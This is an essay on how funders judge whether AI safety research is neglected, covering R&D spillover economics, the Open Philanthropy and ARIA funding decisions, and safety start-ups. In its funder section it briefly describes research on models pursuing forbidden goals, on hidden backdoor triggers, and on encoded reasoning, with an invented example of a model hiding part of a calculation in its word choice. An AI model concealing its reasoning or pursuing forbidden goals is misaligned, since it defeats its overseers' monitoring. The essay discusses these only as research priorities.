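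Christiano's most damaging concession was that developing RLHF early gave safety researchers less of a head start than he had expected. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF worked poorly on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and began to work only on later models. He had thought debate and similar methods would show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they needed. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on methods suited to small models in the meantime.

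The early work was probably useful, but the head start was worth much less than Christiano had hoped. The case for a similar grant today is weaker. Trout notes that companies have refined RLHF and its descendants extensively, so u is now close to zero for most improvements. There may be exceptions, such as an attempt to make a model's errors far rarer than any customer would ask for.

### Research that pays somebody else

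Companies might ignore a good idea because most of the benefit would go to other people. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured how often this happens in American business. This is difficult to measure because one company's research gives useful knowledge to companies with similar technology but also takes customers from competitors.

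To separate these effects, they compared companies' patents to find out who used similar technology, and their sales to find out who competed. Let Tᵢ be a list of the shares of company i's patents that fall in each technical class. The closeness of companies i and j is:

closeness = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

The top of the fraction is the product of the two companies' shares in each patent class, added up across all classes. The bottom adjusts for how concentrated each company's patents are. Closeness is 1 if both companies spread their patents in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. A company with half its patents in batteries and half in screens has a closeness of 0.71 to one that patents only batteries.

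A company should gain from research by companies that use similar technology and lose from research by companies that sell in the same markets. To check that the research itself caused these effects, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter how much companies spend on research whether or not a field has become more promising. The gains from the spread of knowledge were much larger than the losses from competition, and society's return on research was at least twice that of the company doing it.

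Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with 15 more years of data and nearly three times as many companies. They estimated the return on an extra dollar of research at 57.7 percent for society and 13.6 percent for the company that paid for it. Society's return was about four times the company's, up from about three times.

If that ratio held for every project, a company that wanted a 10 percent return would reject a project that returned 5 percent to the company and 20 percent to society. Companies' lack of interest would then be poor evidence against the research. But the ratio is based on averages for companies that had patents and did research, and those averages don't show which rejected projects were good. Research that companies choose to do also has large benefits for others, so a funder can't assume that only neglected research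 does.

Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller companies benefited society less, because those companies tend to work in technical niches where fewer others can use the results. Neglected safety research could have a similar problem. If only three people work on a topic, another researcher may advance it a lot, but few others will be ready to build on the results.

Nobody was asking these companies to pay for AI safety research. Trout argues that safety research should have especially large spillovers, because ideas and algorithms are easier to copy than machinery. Exploratory research also has a high fixed cost, which somebody must pay before anyone knows whether the research will work. A developer that paid it would, like a start-up trying out a new kind of audit, bear the whole loss if the work failed but share the gain with imitators if it succeeded.

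On this view, companies will improve familiar methods and neglect fundamental alternatives, such as systems designed to allow a mathematical proof that they meet a safety requirement. Trout's evidence for the neglect is mostly indirect. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 percent said the field should give safety research higher priority. When the question included biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, the total hardly changed, but fewer people answered "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that experts consider catastrophic risks the most neglected. That is reasonable, but the experts did not have to choose what to give up in exchange, and their answers do not show which projects would succeed.

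Trout suggests that a shared insurer for the leading developers could pay for some of this research, since it would keep more of the benefit, but accepts that an insurer would not pay for research into a wholly new kind of AI with no bearing on its customers' current products. That research would still need grants.

### What funders leave to companies

Funders have begun to say publicly what they expect companies to do without them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety, and its *TAIS RFP* (2025) is a guide for applicants. According to *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, the charity planned to give about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas.

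According to the guide, researchers should study models that skilfully pursue goals their developers have forbidden, and leave aside models that merely misunderstand or make things up. The guide's prediction is that the second kind of failure will "resolve over time" as developers make their models more capable.

The funder looks for more than neglect. One of its favourite topics is encoded reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning contains hidden information that helps it solve a problem. In an invented example, a model stores part of a calculation in its choice between opening with "Sure" and "Alright". The guide gives three reasons for choosing this topic over other ways in which written reasoning can mislead: researchers have neglected it, it is more dangerous, and it is easier to fix. These roughly correspond to u, V and p. The guide also gives low priority to some valuable defences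 against hidden triggers in models because they are too difficult.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, changed its mind about what companies would do. Its Safeguarded AI programme had opened a competition for teams to develop specialised AI that could use mathematical tools to help prove that a system is safe. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it stopped the competition shortly before applications closed because the programme's director, David Dalrymple, now expected general AI models to gain many of these abilities "soon by default". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists that part of the programme as cancelled.

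Dalrymple still believed in the idea, so it was mainly u that had changed. If u fell from 80 percent to 10 percent in the table's second row, the expected gain would drop from 0.16 to 0.02, even though the research was just as good. The programme turned instead to the tools, which it plans to give away. They could be used, for example, to build a firewall for the connections that power grids and water systems rely on, and to prove mathematically that the firewall's software does what it should. Progress at companies made the tools more valuable, because better models can use them better. A funder should therefore ask what companies' work will leave missing as well as what it will replace.

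Some companies also say which research they leave to others. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI do what people intend. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore ideas that fit less neatly with a developer's plans. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the fund's first grants and puts the fund's total at £27 million.

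OpenAI's gift shows that a company may think research is worth doing even if it doesn't do the research itself. The gift is weak evidence about the particular projects, since $7.5 million is very little to a company of OpenAI's size and it was also good publicity.

ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* says that developers favour research on supervising large models, tests for dangerous abilities and some kinds of interpretability, but neglect interpretability on small models, theoretical work and research on making models withstand deliberate attacks. The fund raises money for independent research, so it has an interest in finding gaps. Its list is also undated and may not describe what developers do now. ARIA's experience suggests rechecking any such list before each round of grants.

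### Should the researchers start a company instead?

A funder might also wonder whether researchers should seek grants at all. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a forum post from April 2026, argues that businesses learn quickly from customers whether their work is useful, while researchers who live on grants can spend years persuading funders and one another without finding out. The post adds that successful founders gain money and influence they can use for more safety work.

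Venture capitalists have more money to offer than safety funders do. By one estimate, they invested about $190 billion in AI in 2025. One new AI company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest safety funders give away in a year. An earlier post, *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, adds that safety organisations often raise too little money too late, and could learn from how start-ups raise it.

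The 2026 post *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* also reports the case against. It quotes the writer Kat Woods, who thinks that non-profit funding distorts an organisation's aims slightly but that profit distorts them massively, because customers usually want to improve their own lives rather than the world. It also quotes Hobbhahn, who has argued for selling safety products but fears that it is "very easy to rationalize all of these decisions in the moment", until a company is committed to a path it would never have chosen at the start.

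The post's main cautionary example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit committed to safety and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and about half of its safety researchers left that year. One famous case can't show how often this happens, and supporters of start-ups reply that funders and academic journals distort research too.

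A commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* thinks that almost all start-ups are good for the world, apart from a few that try to build extremely powerful AI or speed up AI research. But the commenter warns that founders who worry about AI safety expected those technologies before most investors did, and are unusually likely to build them when they look for a way to profit from that foresight.

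The argument that customers provide useful feedback is convincing for products whose buyers can see the results, such as software that stops an AI agent from deleting files, but much less convincing for protection against rare disasters. A start-up that could easily raise money from investors has a low u, so a grant would mostly replace money the investors would have provided. A funder could instead pay the company for work its customers won't buy, such as testing whether its monitoring would catch deliberate sabotage and publishing the result.

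### Neglected or already rejected?

A sceptic can object that funders who look for neglected ideas will keep paying for failed ones. If several companies have quietly tried an idea and dropped it, outsiders see the same inactivity as if nobody had thought of it.

The risk that someone funds a bad idea grows with the number of funders who consider it. Suppose ten funders consider the same bad idea, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If only one does, it may see the other nine's lack of interest as proof that the idea is neglected, when it was the best available warning that the idea is bad.

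Suppose companies are ignoring 100 ideas. Nobody has tried 60 of them, and 25 percent of those are good. Companies have tried and dropped the other 40, and only 5 percent of those are good. A funder who cannot tell the two groups apart sees a 17 percent chance of success for each idea, well above the 7.5 percent threshold. Paying for all 100 would find 17 good ideas. A funder with a record of earlier attempts could pay for just the 60 untried ideas and find 15, making 40 fewer grants and missing only two good ideas.

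The objection is therefore a strong reason to look for earlier attempts, but not to avoid neglected research altogether. The funder also needs to know how good each attempt was. Suppose an idea has a 20 percent chance of being good, and a bad idea never succeeds. If a serious attempt at a good idea works half the time, one failure lowers the chance that the idea is good to 11 percent, and a second lowers it to 6 percent, below the threshold. If the attempts were so small that even a good idea would have worked only one time in ten, two failures lower the chance only to 17 percent.

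Christiano's experience with debate suggests that a useful record of an abandoned attempt would also include the size of the models tested. A note saying only that debate "did not work" would have discouraged people from trying again, but if it had included the model size, they would have known when to retry. The record should also include what result would have counted as success, how much the attempt cost and why it stopped. A company may drop a project because the method failed, the budget ran out, the lead researcher left or another product looked more profitable.

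Open Philanthropy's guidance on unlearning, which means making a model forget dangerous knowledge, shows how a funder can use such a record. It cites studies in which existing methods "utterly fail", and still invites proposals, but a new method has to pass a demanding test. Attackers receive the model and some of the facts it was supposed to forget, and use them to try to recover other facts they have not seen. If they succeed, the model still contained the knowledge. An applicant with an old idea under a new name would probably fail this test before anyone had spent much money.

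Companies have little reason to publish their failures, since this would save their rivals money. Funders can require the people they pay to publish failures, and can ask researchers at companies in confidence whether anyone has tried an idea. ARIA's public explanation of its cancelled competition is also useful, because other funders can learn from it that the reason was what companies would do anyway, rather than a failed experiment.

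A record is even more valuable to funders who expect most of their projects to fail. *AI safety undervalues founders* recommends that funders take this "hits-based" approach and look for ideas from people outside the field. Such a funder can use its results to check its estimate of p. If 20 independent projects each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 percent. If each has only a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 36 percent, so a funder that estimated 20 percent should doubt its judgement after 20 failures in a row.

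The funder can also check its estimate of u by following up on the proposals it turned down. Suppose it rejects 50 proposals, thinking each has an 80 percent chance of going undone, and finds three years later that other people have done 30 of them. Then its estimate of u was far too high, unless it had mostly turned down the proposals that were most likely to find money elsewhere.
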